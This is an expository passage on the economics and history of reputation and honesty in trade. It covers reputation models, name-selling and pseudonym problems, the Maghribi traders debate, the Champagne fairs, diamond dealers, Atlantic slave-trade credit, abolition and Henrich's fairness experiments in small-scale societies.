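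Suppose the shopkeeper has ten regular customers, each worth a profit of 1 per period, and can cheat one of them out of 5. If the cheated customer tells nobody, he loses only her business, and he is honest only if d is at least 0.83. If she tells the other nine and they all leave, he loses 10 per period, and a d of 0.33 is enough to keep him honest.

Public reputation can also protect the tourist, whom the shopkeeper could otherwise cheat without consequence. If the tourist can warn the ten regulars, and they care how the shop treats strangers, the shopkeeper has the same reason to be honest with the tourist as with them.

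The weakness of public reputation is that a shopkeeper who will lose all ten customers for cheating one would do better to cheat all ten before the news spreads. That brings in 50, so d must again be at least 0.83 for honesty to pay. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm expands its production for this reason. They find that the threat of losing customers can still work if the expansion is not too large. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the increase can be as much as twenty times the firm's honest output.

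Klein and Leffler assume that customers share everything they learn without effort and never forget it. If news of cheating spreads imperfectly, or new customers who haven't heard it keep arriving, cheating becomes more profitable. Customers also need to know whom to blame. If a buyer can't tell which farm grew a bad apple, she may stop buying apples, and the farm responsible bears only a small part of the loss.

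Buyers do not always report what they know. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared receiving it in return. They also cite two early studies which suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some products, while positive comments had no clear effect. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) count how fast buyers learn, including from one another, among the main factors that determine whether reputation leads to efficient trade. A larger market can add witnesses to a seller's conduct, though they may be strangers who never meet.

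### The price of honesty

Competition ought to help honest traders, since unhappy customers can go elsewhere, but it also tends to reduce p, the profit from honest trade. If p falls to zero, the shopkeeper loses no future profit by cheating, so any gain from it is worth taking, however patient he is. Klein and Leffler conclude that if buyers can't check quality before they pay, firms that charge the perfectly competitive price will always cheat. Buyers who understand this pay only for the lowest quality they can verify, so better products disappear even though people want them.

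Honest firms must therefore charge more than their costs. If d is 0.95 and g is 50, the honest profit must be at least 2.63 per period when customers always discover cheating, and twice that when they discover it half the time. Klein and Leffler compare this price premium to "protection money" that customers pay to make a firm keep its word. They credit an early version of the idea to Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

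Such profits attract new firms, but a newcomer can't win customers with a lower price, because they would take it as a sign that he meant to cheat. Newcomers instead spend money on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. This spending rises until the premium gives only a normal return on it, so an honest firm need not be unusually profitable overall, though it still has a lot to lose. Even customers who don't care about the carpet can infer from it that the owner can't recover his money by cheating them and moving away. Klein and Leffler explain some advertising in the same way.

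Chains have a related problem because their branches share a name. If the owner of a roadside restaurant serves stale food, he keeps the savings, but the other branches bear part of the damage. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, argues that the contracts deal with this by giving the branch owner a stream of extra profit that he would lose if the chain ended his contract, rather than by trying to specify good performance. A chain can also own the land and lease it to him, so that he loses whatever he spent on fixtures if it ends the lease.

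Growth in commerce can therefore push conduct either way, because more frequent dealing strengthens the reason to be honest while thinner margins weaken it. The effect of thinner margins gives a precise form to Hirschman's complaint that perfect competition leaves no room for lasting relationships. Competition does this harm only when buyers can't inspect quality, which they can for, say, plain wooden chairs. Klein and Leffler note that for some goods, buyers may settle for low quality if the premium that keeps sellers honest exceeds what the better product is worth to them.

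### New names

Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheat can't return to the industry under a new name. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper can buy a new name for c and carry on trading as before. Being caught then costs him only c in the next period, which is worth d·c to him today, so cheating pays whenever g exceeds q·d·c. Since q and d are at most 1, cheating always pays if the new name costs less than g.

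A new name must cost about 53 to deter a trader who can gain 50 by cheating, if d is 0.95 and discovery is certain. If it cost more than 200, the whole value of honest trade to a newcomer, no honest person would enter. Cabral suggests that sellers might have to spend the money on advertising before their first sale. The advertisements don't have to inform or persuade anyone, because their only purpose is to make starting again expensive.

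On the internet, a person may be able to take a new name with no effort or expense. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members discovered the deception, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. After that group expelled her, she joined another, and at last report she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

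In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, he gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. If names were permanent, players could punish a cheat in the next period, and nearly everyone would cooperate. But any player can take a new name for free, so a cheat can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

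One solution is for everyone to cooperate until somebody cheats and then for everyone to stop. This deters cheating, but one mistake would end cooperation for the whole population. An arrangement that withstands mistakes better makes newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. A player who has gone through this once doesn't want to do it again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better when mistakes happen and the population is large. If a tenth of the players are replaced each period, the average player under this arrangement gets about 95 percent of what full cooperation would give.

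The loss is modest, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick note that new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and that when two people trade cards for the game *Magic*, the one without a reputation has to send his card first and hope that the other reciprocates. An entry fee could deter cheats instead, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest poor person.

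Their preferred remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary checks a player's identity and issues one certificate for each market, using a form of encryption that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. The player stays anonymous but can't start again with another certificate, and other players can treat anyone without one as a likely cheat. Reputation can therefore work among anonymous players, provided someone can limit each of them to one identity per market.

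### Names that outlive their owners

The doux commerce thesis also concerns organizations, whose members retire, resign and die. A selfish manager who leaves next month has little reason to protect the firm's reputation for the next twenty years. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, emphasizes that in the theory Kreps (1990) presents in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, the reputation belongs to the firm itself. The firm is an intangible name, and successive managers have an interest in keeping that name good.

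The edegan.com summary *Kreps (1990)* (2016) sets out the model. In each period a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she does, the seller earns 1 by honoring her trust or 2 by abusing it. A seller who lived forever would honor her trust if d were at least one half. Kreps's sellers last only one period, but each buys the firm's name from the one before and can sell it to the next. If he abuses the buyer's trust, the name becomes worthless. Cheating earns him an extra 1 but loses him the price of the name, so he stays honest if the name sells for more than 1. Likewise, our shopkeeper has a reason to be honest on his last day if he can sell the shop's name for more than the 50 he would gain by cheating.

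The name is valuable only because people believe it is. If buyers decide never to trust anyone, nobody will pay for a good name, and sellers will have no reason to maintain one. Another objection in the summary is that names in this model don't gain value with use, so a name that sellers have honored for a century is worth no more than one they have honored for a week.

In Tadelis (1999), *What's in a Name?*, names have value for a different reason. Sellers differ in quality, and customers don't see when a firm changes hands, so a shop's long record of honesty may belong to a previous owner. A good name is then worth buying even if everyone knows when the market will end. The paper also shows that good names can't end up only with good sellers. If they did, customers would pay a lot to any firm with a good name, and bad sellers would want to buy one too. In a related model, Tadelis (2001),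 *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

Economists disagree about whether selling names improves conduct overall. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately keeps owners honest before they leave. Filipovich (2000) finds that in several economies with overlapping generations of traders, trade in names does not improve outcomes and can make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that when owners can sell their trademarks, successful firms collect the full value of their reputation at the sale but earn smaller rewards for good work before it, which may weaken their reason to behave well in those earlier years. If people prefer money sooner, everyone in their model is worse off.

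Even an honest owner may have a dishonest clerk. A clerk who pockets a tourist's change keeps all of it, while the owner's reputation suffers. Rietz and his co-authors quote Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole, who wrote in 1989 that nobody had clarified why individuals refrain from milking a firm's reputation. One possible answer is that the honesty condition also applies inside the firm. If the job pays more than the clerk could earn elsewhere, the difference is his p, and he loses it if the owner catches and dismisses him. This requires the owner to watch the clerk, while customers still have to watch the owner.

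### Conduct without character

Reputation can make a trader act honestly without changing his character. For this to work, he must look ahead and expect profitable trade, he must keep an identity that others recognize, and people who see what he does must tell those he hopes to trade with. He does not have to feel anything, so an AI-run firm could in principle meet these conditions.

Cabral uses "trust" for the expectation that someone will do something and "reputation" for the belief that someone is a certain kind of person. A record of honest dealing can justify trust, but not the belief that a trader is an honest person, because Hume's knave would have the same record. A customer buying a bottle of water needs only trust, but one who leaves her house keys with the shopkeeper while she is abroad needs to be right about the shopkeeper's character.

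Reputation can also lead traders to keep promises that harm other people. Cabral notes that the same reasoning explains how competing sellers sustain an agreement to fix prices. For each seller, p is his share of the cartel's profit and g is what he would gain by undercutting the others. If d is high enough, they all keep to the agreement and their customers pay more. The condition leaves out harm to anyone who can't punish the trader by withdrawing future business.

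### What nobody can observe

Much of what people promise each other is hard to check even afterwards, which is the objection to relying on reputation. A mechanic replaces a part that was working, and the customer leaves happy and comes back next year. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis discuss experts of this kind, who may be tempted to do what the client expects whether or not it is right. If customers detect only one such fraud in fifty, the shopkeeper's d has to be at least 0.996 for honesty to pay, and if they never detect it, no amount of patience will make him honest.

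Kreps saw a deeper difficulty in employment. No contract can list everything that may happen over twenty years, so the employer usually decides as problems arise, and the employee has to trust him to be fair. Itoh explains that unforeseen events also make it hard to agree afterwards whether the employer was fair. If orders collapse and he cuts everyone's hours, some workers may see a fair sharing of the burden while others see a broken promise. Kreps thought corporate culture helps by supplying principles that both sides know in advance. A rule such as "we cut hours before we cut jobs" gives workers a way to judge the employer. But even a rule that everyone knows can be ambiguous when something new happens, and in 1990 Kreps thought economists still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen.

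Traders who care about more than money can make some of these exchanges work without reputation. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models two people who trade once and don't know beforehand which of them will be the seller. Each chooses the price he would ask as seller and the highest price he would pay as buyer. He weighs his own expected payoff against the payoff he would get if the other person used the same strategy. The weight on the second payoff, κ (kappa), measures his morality in Kant's sense of acting only as he would want everyone to act. A purely selfish trader has a κ of zero.

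Suppose an object is worth 20 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Two selfish people can get stuck if each would ask more than 60 as a seller and pay less than 20 as a buyer, because neither can profit by changing only his own prices. Now let one of them have a κ of 0.01. If he changes both of his prices to 40, he still won't trade with his partner, so he loses nothing. But if two people both used his new prices, they would trade and each would gain 20. That gain is worth 0.2 to him after multiplying by his κ, so he makes the change and the deadlock is no longer stable. Rivero-Wildemauwe finds that even the slightest morality also removes the inefficient outcomes when one side has private information, provided that every possible trade is worth making.

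More morality is needed when some trades are wasteful. Suppose the seller knows that his object is defective. It is worth 20 to him and only 10 to the buyer, but she will pay 50 because she thinks it is sound. Selling it earns him 30 and destroys 10 of value. Under Rivero-Wildemauwe's formula, he refrains only if 10κ is at least 30(1 − κ), so κ must be at least 0.75. Altruism, meaning direct concern for the other person's payoff, is generally less effective in these models. A fairly high degree of it is needed even when every trade is worthwhile.

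Moral preferences therefore make more trade possible, but a weak moral preference makes the most difference where traders give up the least by being honest. The model takes κ as given, so it shows what moral traders can achieve together, not whether trading made them moral. It is compatible with both Montesquieu's hope that commerce refines people and Hirsch's fear that it uses up the morality they inherited.

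## Merchant history: honesty among traders and its limits

The honesty condition gives a selfish trader a reason to keep his word, but real merchants may have kept theirs for other reasons. Economic historians have looked for those reasons in long-distance trade, where cheating was easiest. Their best-known case is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants whose families came from the Muslim western Mediterranean. A Maghribi in Fustat (Old Cairo) with pepper to sell in Palermo could avoid the voyage by having an agent there sell it. The agent could then report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

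### Letters from a synagogue storeroom

Historians know the Maghribi traders almost entirely from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about them, mostly letters between merchants and agents. The economist Avner Greif used such letters in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) to argue that a "coalition" kept agents honest. Its members employed only each other and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. If a known cheat sent out goods of his own, the agents handling them could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

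In this account, merchants can join a boycott out of self-interest, without any loyalty to each other. An agent whom everyone else shuns has little future business to lose by stealing, so a merchant would have to pay him more than other agents to keep him honest. In Greif's model, all agents are equally inclined to cheat, so merchants avoid a known cheat because of his poor prospects, not because cheating reveals a bad character. This reasoning works only while everyone expects the boycott to hold. If agents are costly to replace and news is patchy, a merchant may prefer to keep one who has cheated.

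The letters show how an accusation could damage a trader's business. Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was rumored to have embezzled another Maghribi's money. He complained that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg's finding that Abun cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. Another trader, Samhun ben Da'ud, wrote that his reputation was being ruined. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* explains that he had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors, but the associate had not done so, and the creditors had sent angry letters around the Mediterranean. Fear of such letters may have kept many agents honest, but the letters could also hurt a trader when someone else had failed to pay.

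### Boycott or court

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, denied that the coalition existed. They pointed out that Maghribi partnerships usually rested on deeds drawn up in court. One Tunisian merchant had his dead partner's letters certified to support a claim for money the partner had owed him. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Maghribis also formed partnerships with Muslims, who were not in the coalition, so something other than the fear of expulsion must have kept those partners honest.

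Edwards and Ogilvie doubted that news could travel fast enough for a boycott. A young merchant in Jerusalem did not know whether his father and brother in Spain believed he was still alive, and two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third a year after he had died. Traders also did not always believe what they heard. Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo told his partner Yeshu'a that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said. An accuser also had a reason to lie if the accused agent could end a boycott only by paying him compensation.

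Greif replied that he had always said the Maghribis used courts, and that the question was whether a court could stop an agent overseas from cheating. He counted the disputes between merchants and agents in the works his critics cited, and found four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. The critics had cited one of those four cases thirteen times. He found between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents of the Maghribis, or less than 2 percent. In Genoa, by comparison, people from outside the city sent or carried at least 18 percent of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. He also argued that a merchant can ask about an agent before hiring him, and so doesn't need to hear about every fraud in the Mediterranean.

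A quarrel from around 1040 shows why the two sides can read the same papers so differently. A merchant in Fustat named Ya'qub accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya, of keeping the money from a sale. After appealing to the court several times without result, Ya'qub warned that he would have to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities everywhere, especially in Jerusalem, where almost every community had representatives. Yahya complained that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were holding it back. Edwards and Ogilvie see a working legal system in this case, while Greif sees a court that could not make Yahya pay. But Ya'qub made his threat in a court document, so the court at least helped him publicize the accusation.

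Khalluf's motive in the pepper sales is harder to interpret. He sold some of Yeshu'a's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with Yeshu'a, although he had no legal duty to and was planning to do less business with him. Greif infers that Khalluf was protecting his reputation among the other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to an unsatisfactory partnership. Nothing in the episode rules out that he simply thought sharing was fair.

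These scholars now disagree less than their tone suggests. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts, though they say it was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, finds that the business community enforced good behavior as a group, but not in the way Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, uses more than 200 of the letters to explain how such a network might have supported trade.

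In all these accounts, outside pressure explains much of the traders' honesty. Members of the community that applied this pressure already shared a religion, ancestral towns and relatives before they made any particular deal. But commerce also helped hold the community together. Greif notes that a trader who wanted agents had a reason to stay on good terms with the group, and that when Maghribis married into Egyptian trading families, they shifted more of their business to the places where those families traded.

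### Judges at the fairs

Gossip works less well among thousands of merchants who seldom meet the same person twice. In thirteenth-century Europe, the main meeting place for such merchants was the Champagne fairs, held six times a year in rotation among four towns in what is now northeastern France. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a model to show how a judge with no power to seize goods could have kept strangers honest there.

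Before making a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether his partner has ignored an earlier judgment. If so, the trader walks away. If the partner's record is clean but he cheats, the trader can complain, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records his refusal, and the next trader who asks will avoid him. He therefore does better to pay any award smaller than the value of his future trade at the fairs. The judge hears complaints only from traders who asked first, so each has a reason to pay the fee instead of leaving the checking to others. Traders don't need to know everyone's history, because they can rely on the judge's list of unpaid judgments.

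Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that the fairs themselves did not work this way. They find that public institutions enforced the contracts, and that the fairs rose and declined with the rulers' policies. In a 2015 column at Naked Capitalism, they state flatly that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, discusses some later researchers who even doubt that medieval merchants had a distinct code of their own.

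The model still soundly explains how a shared record can let strangers judge each other by reputation, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants managed this without a state. The counts of Champagne drew revenue from the fairs, so they had the motive Montesquieu described for treating merchants well.

### A handshake over diamonds

New York's diamond dealers are a better example of merchants who avoid public courts. Diamonds are small, valuable and easy to hide, and dealers often sell them on credit, so a dishonest buyer could disappear with a fortune. The dealers nevertheless seal large sales with a handshake and a Yiddish blessing. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how members of the Diamond Dealers Club agree to bring their disputes to its arbitrators, who can fine, suspend or expel them. If a member ignores a judgment, the club displays his name and informs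 diamond exchanges in other countries. If he pays promptly, the club keeps the case secret. A dealer who loses a case can therefore save his reputation by paying, and an innocent dealer is less exposed to rumor than Abun was.

Expulsion alone might not deter a dealer who is about to retire, or one who is holding stones worth more than he expects to earn in the rest of his career. Richman (2006) explains the industry's family firms and close ethnic community as responses to this danger. A dealer who hopes to leave the business to his son has a reason to protect its reputation until he retires, much as Kreps's sellers do when they hope to sell their businesses. Many dealers and brokers are also Orthodox Jews who live among the people they trade with. Someone who fled with the diamonds would lose his synagogue, his neighbors and perhaps his children's marriage prospects as well as his trade.

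It is hard to say how much of the traders' honesty depends on family and synagogue. Bernstein later studied the American cotton trade, which no single religious community dominates. The trade has had its own private legal system since the mid-1800s, and merchants promptly obey its arbitrators. So merchants don't need a shared religion to deal honestly, though they may need a well-run trade association.

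### Businessmen in Wisconsin

The sociologist Stewart Macaulay found that even ordinary manufacturers with good courts nearby seldom relied on them. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), he interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. A buyer would order machine parts on one printed form and the seller would accept on another with conflicting terms, so they often had no legally binding contract. One packaging manufacturer found in its records that this was true of most of its orders. Buyers also expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid the seller's expenses, even where the law would have entitled the seller to lost profit as well.

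When something went wrong, the two sides telephoned each other and worked it out. They believed a firm should keep its commitments and stand behind its product. Salesmen had often known their customers' purchasing agents for years, and whoever let the other down would have to face him again. Insisting on a detailed contract suggested distrust, and a lawsuit usually ended the relationship. Companies did turn to the law when the relationship was already over, for example when a manufacturer dropped a dealer.

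Macaulay's businessmen fit the doux commerce thesis better than the Maghribis or the diamond dealers, because much of their friendship grew out of their business. A salesman and a buyer who shared neither a religion nor a family became considerate of each other by dealing together. But this took years of repeated orders between the same few people, and the interviews do not show how either man would have treated a customer he would never see again.

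The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned observations like these into a general argument in *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985). He objected that economists who treated people as isolated calculators, and theorists who treated them as obedient followers of rules absorbed in childhood, both ignored people's actual relationships. He argued that people trust those they or their friends have dealt with more than they trust institutions or human nature. On this view, a market makes people honest only to the extent that it gives them such relationships.

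Granovetter thought that personal ties could make dishonesty easier as well as discourage it. A bookkeeper can embezzle for years because her employer trusts her. Large frauds usually need a team whose members can rely on one another, so social ties can help thieves work together just as they can help merchants.

### What survives on paper

The records behind these cases have gaps that matter for the thesis. Partners who worked together for twenty years wrote many more letters than partners who fell out over the first cargo. The Geniza also holds mainly the papers of traders who joined one synagogue, and nobody deposited them systematically. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Geniza therefore cannot be used to measure how much the traders relied on the law. The same problem affects any estimate of how often they cheated.

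An effective boycott threat would seldom have to be carried out, so it would leave few traces. Edwards and Ogilvie accused Greif of using this argument to excuse a lack of evidence. Greif denied it and tested a prediction of his account. When a merchant also works as an agent, others hold his goods and owe him money, so he would lose more in a boycott and others can trust him more. Where group reputation matters, traders should therefore tend to do both jobs. Greif found that 71 percent of the Maghribis who appeared repeatedly in the records did both, compared with 21 percent of traders in twelfth-century Genoa. This supports his account, though other differences between the two societies could also explain the gap.

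Archives cannot reveal frauds that nobody noticed. If Khalluf had reported a false price and got away with it, his letters would look like an honest man's. Merchants' papers therefore mostly record conduct and reveal little about character. Nor did any of the groups studied have only commerce to keep them honest. The Maghribis had their religion and their courts, the diamond dealers had their families, and the Wisconsin manufacturers knew that they could sue.

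### Credit secured by people

Merchants in the Atlantic slave trade kept promises to each other across an ocean. At Old Calabar, a port in what is now southeastern Nigeria, British captains advanced goods on credit to local merchants, who used them to buy captives inland. Lovejoy and Richardson (1999), in *Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History*, describe how the merchants left people, often their own relatives, with the captains as pawns to secure the debt. The captain returned the pawns if the merchant delivered the promised captives, but if the merchant defaulted, the captain could take the pawns across the Atlantic and sell them.

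A merchant's son was good security for a debt because his father valued him far more than the captain did, and so had a strong reason to pay. The arrangement protected the captain's goods by endangering someone who had borrowed nothing. The merchants also had to trust the captains. A captain who sailed away with pawns after their families had paid would gain a few captives but expose the next British ship to reprisals.

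The trading partners knew each other. Some Old Calabar merchants wrote to British traders in English and sent their sons to England for schooling. The two sides traded repeatedly, had personal contact and cared about their reputations, all of which is supposed to civilize people, but none of this protected the captives. It did not always protect the merchants either. In 1767, several English captains helped one Old Calabar town ambush its rivals from another. The attackers killed hundreds of people, and the captains took survivors away as slaves.

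Pawns were only one way to secure credit. Lovejoy and Richardson (2001) find that Europeans apparently did not hold them at Bonny, on the Angolan coast, or at Ouidah after 1727. Pearson and Richardson (2008) argue in *Social capital, institutional innovation and Atlantic trade before 1800* that personal ties had limits for British merchants, and that those who developed less personal ways of doing business gained a considerable advantage. By giving merchants better ways to trust each other, these improvements helped the British slave trade grow faster than ever before between 1750 and 1807, increasing the number of people enslaved.

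### Promises and distant strangers

The historian Thomas Haskell nevertheless argued that commerce helped to end the slave trade. *The Antislavery Debate* (1992), a collection by Bender, Ashworth and colleagues, reprints the two 1985 essays in which he made the case. Haskell started from the fact that people can know about a stranger's suffering without feeling responsible for it. Someone who hears of a famine on another continent may regret it and carry on with his day, because nothing he ordinarily does would help. He begins to feel responsible when he sees that his own actions are connected to the suffering and has a familiar way to intervene.

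Haskell thought that long-distance trade taught people to see such connections. A merchant who promises to pay a debt in Jamaica in nine months must think about remote consequences and treat them as his own doing. People who did this every day got used to the idea that they could affect distant events, and some of them began to feel guilty about suffering that earlier generations had accepted. In the early 1790s, British campaigners asked households to stop buying sugar from the West Indies. A family that had never met a slave could now see a connection between its sugar and the slave's situation, and had a simple way to act on it. Commerce might extend concern to outsiders in this way, which ordinary contact between traders does not do.

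Haskell was arguing against David Brion Davis, another historian of slavery. Davis held that abolitionism succeeded partly because it suited the capitalist class, whose leaders had an economic interest in free labor. In his account, they could condemn slavery sincerely without seeing how this made wage labor look better. Haskell answered that class interest could not explain where abolitionism came from or why it became effective, according to the Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, is skeptical of explanations that derive the campaign from capitalism and draws attention to the campaign's moral dimension.

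Slave traders are an obvious difficulty for Haskell. Their business required them to keep long-distance promises and think carefully about remote consequences, yet the merchants of Liverpool fought to keep the trade legal. Haskell can reply that the market made the new sense of responsibility possible without imposing it on everyone. But the Dutch, whom Smith ranked as the most faithful to their word, produced no mass movement comparable to Britain's. They gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in their American colonies until 1863, thirty years after Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the British Empire. Something besides commerce must have made the difference in Britain, and religion is a strong candidate. Nine of the twelve men who founded the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers. Several were also successful businessmen, so we cannot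 tell from their example how much they learned from trade and how much from their religion.

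## Experiments on fairness in small-scale societies

Anonymous games played once for real money come closer than merchants' letters to showing how people behave when nobody can catch them. Since the late 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large team of fieldworkers have used such games to compare people who buy all their food with people who buy almost none.

### The first fifteen societies

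University students in many countries play the ultimatum game in much the same way, offering 40 to 45 percent of the money on average and rejecting an offer of 20 percent about half the time. In 1996, Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less and accepted nearly everything. To test whether this result was unusual, he and his colleagues compared fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries, using stakes of at least a day's local wages. They published a short report in 2001 and a full account, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005).

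Average offers ranged from a quarter of the money to well over half. The manuscript of *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* lists the results by group, including these seven:

| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | Not comparable (the researcher invented the low offers) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | Farming and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
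| Orma (Kenya) | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Farming and foraging | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Farming | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | Farming | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Players did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society, although they would have if everyone were purely selfish. The team also ran dictator games in three of the societies, and the average gift was 20 percent among the Hadza, 31 percent among the Orma and 32 percent among the Tsimane. In six groups they ran a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to leave in a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half or doubles it, then divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. The Machiguenga contributed 22 percent on average and the Aché 65 percent.

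To explain the differences, the fieldworkers ranked the societies. They stood in a line, compared the people they had studied with those of their neighbors in the line, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. One ranking, which they called payoffs to cooperation, recorded how far people's livelihood depended on working with others outside the immediate family. They also built an index of market integration by averaging each society's ranks for market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. Together the two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variance in average ultimatum offers between societies. The equation they fitted, with offers as percentages, was

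**average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × market integration**

The Machiguenga scored 1 for cooperation and 4.5 for markets, so the equation predicts an average offer of 34 percent. The Lamalera scored 7 and 9, which gives 52 percent. Cooperation accounts for about 13 points of the predicted 18-point gap, and the market index for the other 5. The Lamalera, the most generous people in the study, may therefore have learned to share by hunting whales rather than by trading. When a crew brings in a catch, a designated person cuts it into shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. Nearly two-thirds of Lamalera players split the stake equally, and most of the others gave away more than half.

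Individual players' age, sex, wealth and schooling generally did not predict what they offered. In six groups, people who had worked for wages offered no more than those who hadn't, but among the Orma they offered more. If trading directly made people fairer, those in each village who dealt most with the market should have been the fairest, but in most places they weren't.

### Counting purchased calories

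Ranking the societies by eye was the weakest part of the first phase, because the people doing it knew the societies well and the market index included much besides trade. For the second phase, Henrich measured market integration as the percentage of calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, averaged across each community. The Hadza bought none of their calories, the Tsimane 7 percent, Gusii farmers in Kenya 28 percent, the Orma 72 percent, and people in Accra and rural Missouri 100 percent.

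The team played dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new to the project. The stake was a day's local wage. Henrich's statistical models also controlled for each player's age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The table shows how much more Player 1 is estimated to offer, in percentage points of the stake, in a community that buys all of its food than in one that buys none. It also shows how much more a Christian or Muslim Player 1 is estimated to offer than one who follows a local religion or none.

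| Game | Full market integration | World religion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 11 | 0 | 11 |

An increase of 17 points is large, because average dictator offers in the fifteen populations ranged only from 26 to 47 percent. It is also the result in the table most relevant to the question of character. The estimated market effect was largest in the dictator game, where Player 2 has no veto, yet market life should have made no difference there if it only made people wary of rejection. Henrich also checked whether fear of punishment explained the results in the other two games by adding each population's average willingness to punish to the models. The estimates for markets and religion did not change.

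The religion estimates are much less reliable. About 89 percent of players followed a world religion, and those who didn't were concentrated in a few populations. When Henrich allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, but the effect of markets remained. He calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

Community size had no consistent relationship with offers, but it strongly predicted punishment. In the smallest communities, Player 2 in the ultimatum game and the onlooker in the punishment game would most often let any division pass. The model predicts that in a community of 5,000 they would most often punish anything less than an equal split. Henrich's explanation is that gossip can keep people honest in a camp of fifty, but a town needs people who will punish a stranger at their own expense. Market integration did not make players more willing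 to punish. Once the model included community size, ultimatum game players from more market-integrated communities were less likely to reject a low offer.

In most populations, people gave less when an onlooker could fine them for meanness than they did in the plain dictator game, a result relevant to Fred Hirsch's work. Henrich leaves the reason open. One possible explanation is crowding out, in which a player who knows the fine treats it as the price of being mean instead of thinking about what is fair.

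### A rule for strangers

Henrich argues that people in market societies learn norms for brief dealings with strangers. Every society has rules about how to treat relatives, friends and superiors, but these don't much help a man selling a goat to someone he has never met. If a community develops a rule that strangers deserve a fair deal, its members can trade with many more people and may prosper. The rule spreads when other communities copy it or when the community that has it conquers them. Children who grow up with the rule come to value fairness for its own sake and follow the rule even in an anonymous game.

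This mechanism is norm learning, one of five in the eighteenth-century texts, and it fits the results better than the other four. Reputation can't explain a gift that nobody can trace to the giver. Sympathy through contact has little chance to develop when the players never meet. Anger and pride play little part in dividing a day's wages with a stranger. Selection is part of Henrich's theory, but there it acts on whole societies and their rules, while in the eighteenth-century version it acted on individual traders.

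Low offers need not mean that people are selfish in daily life. In a 2016 Evonomics essay, Henrich argues that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favoring their family and local network over strangers. Under a market norm, a shopkeeper should not cheat a tourist even if the money would help his brother. Someone from a kin-based society might think it shameful to give a stranger money that his brother needs.

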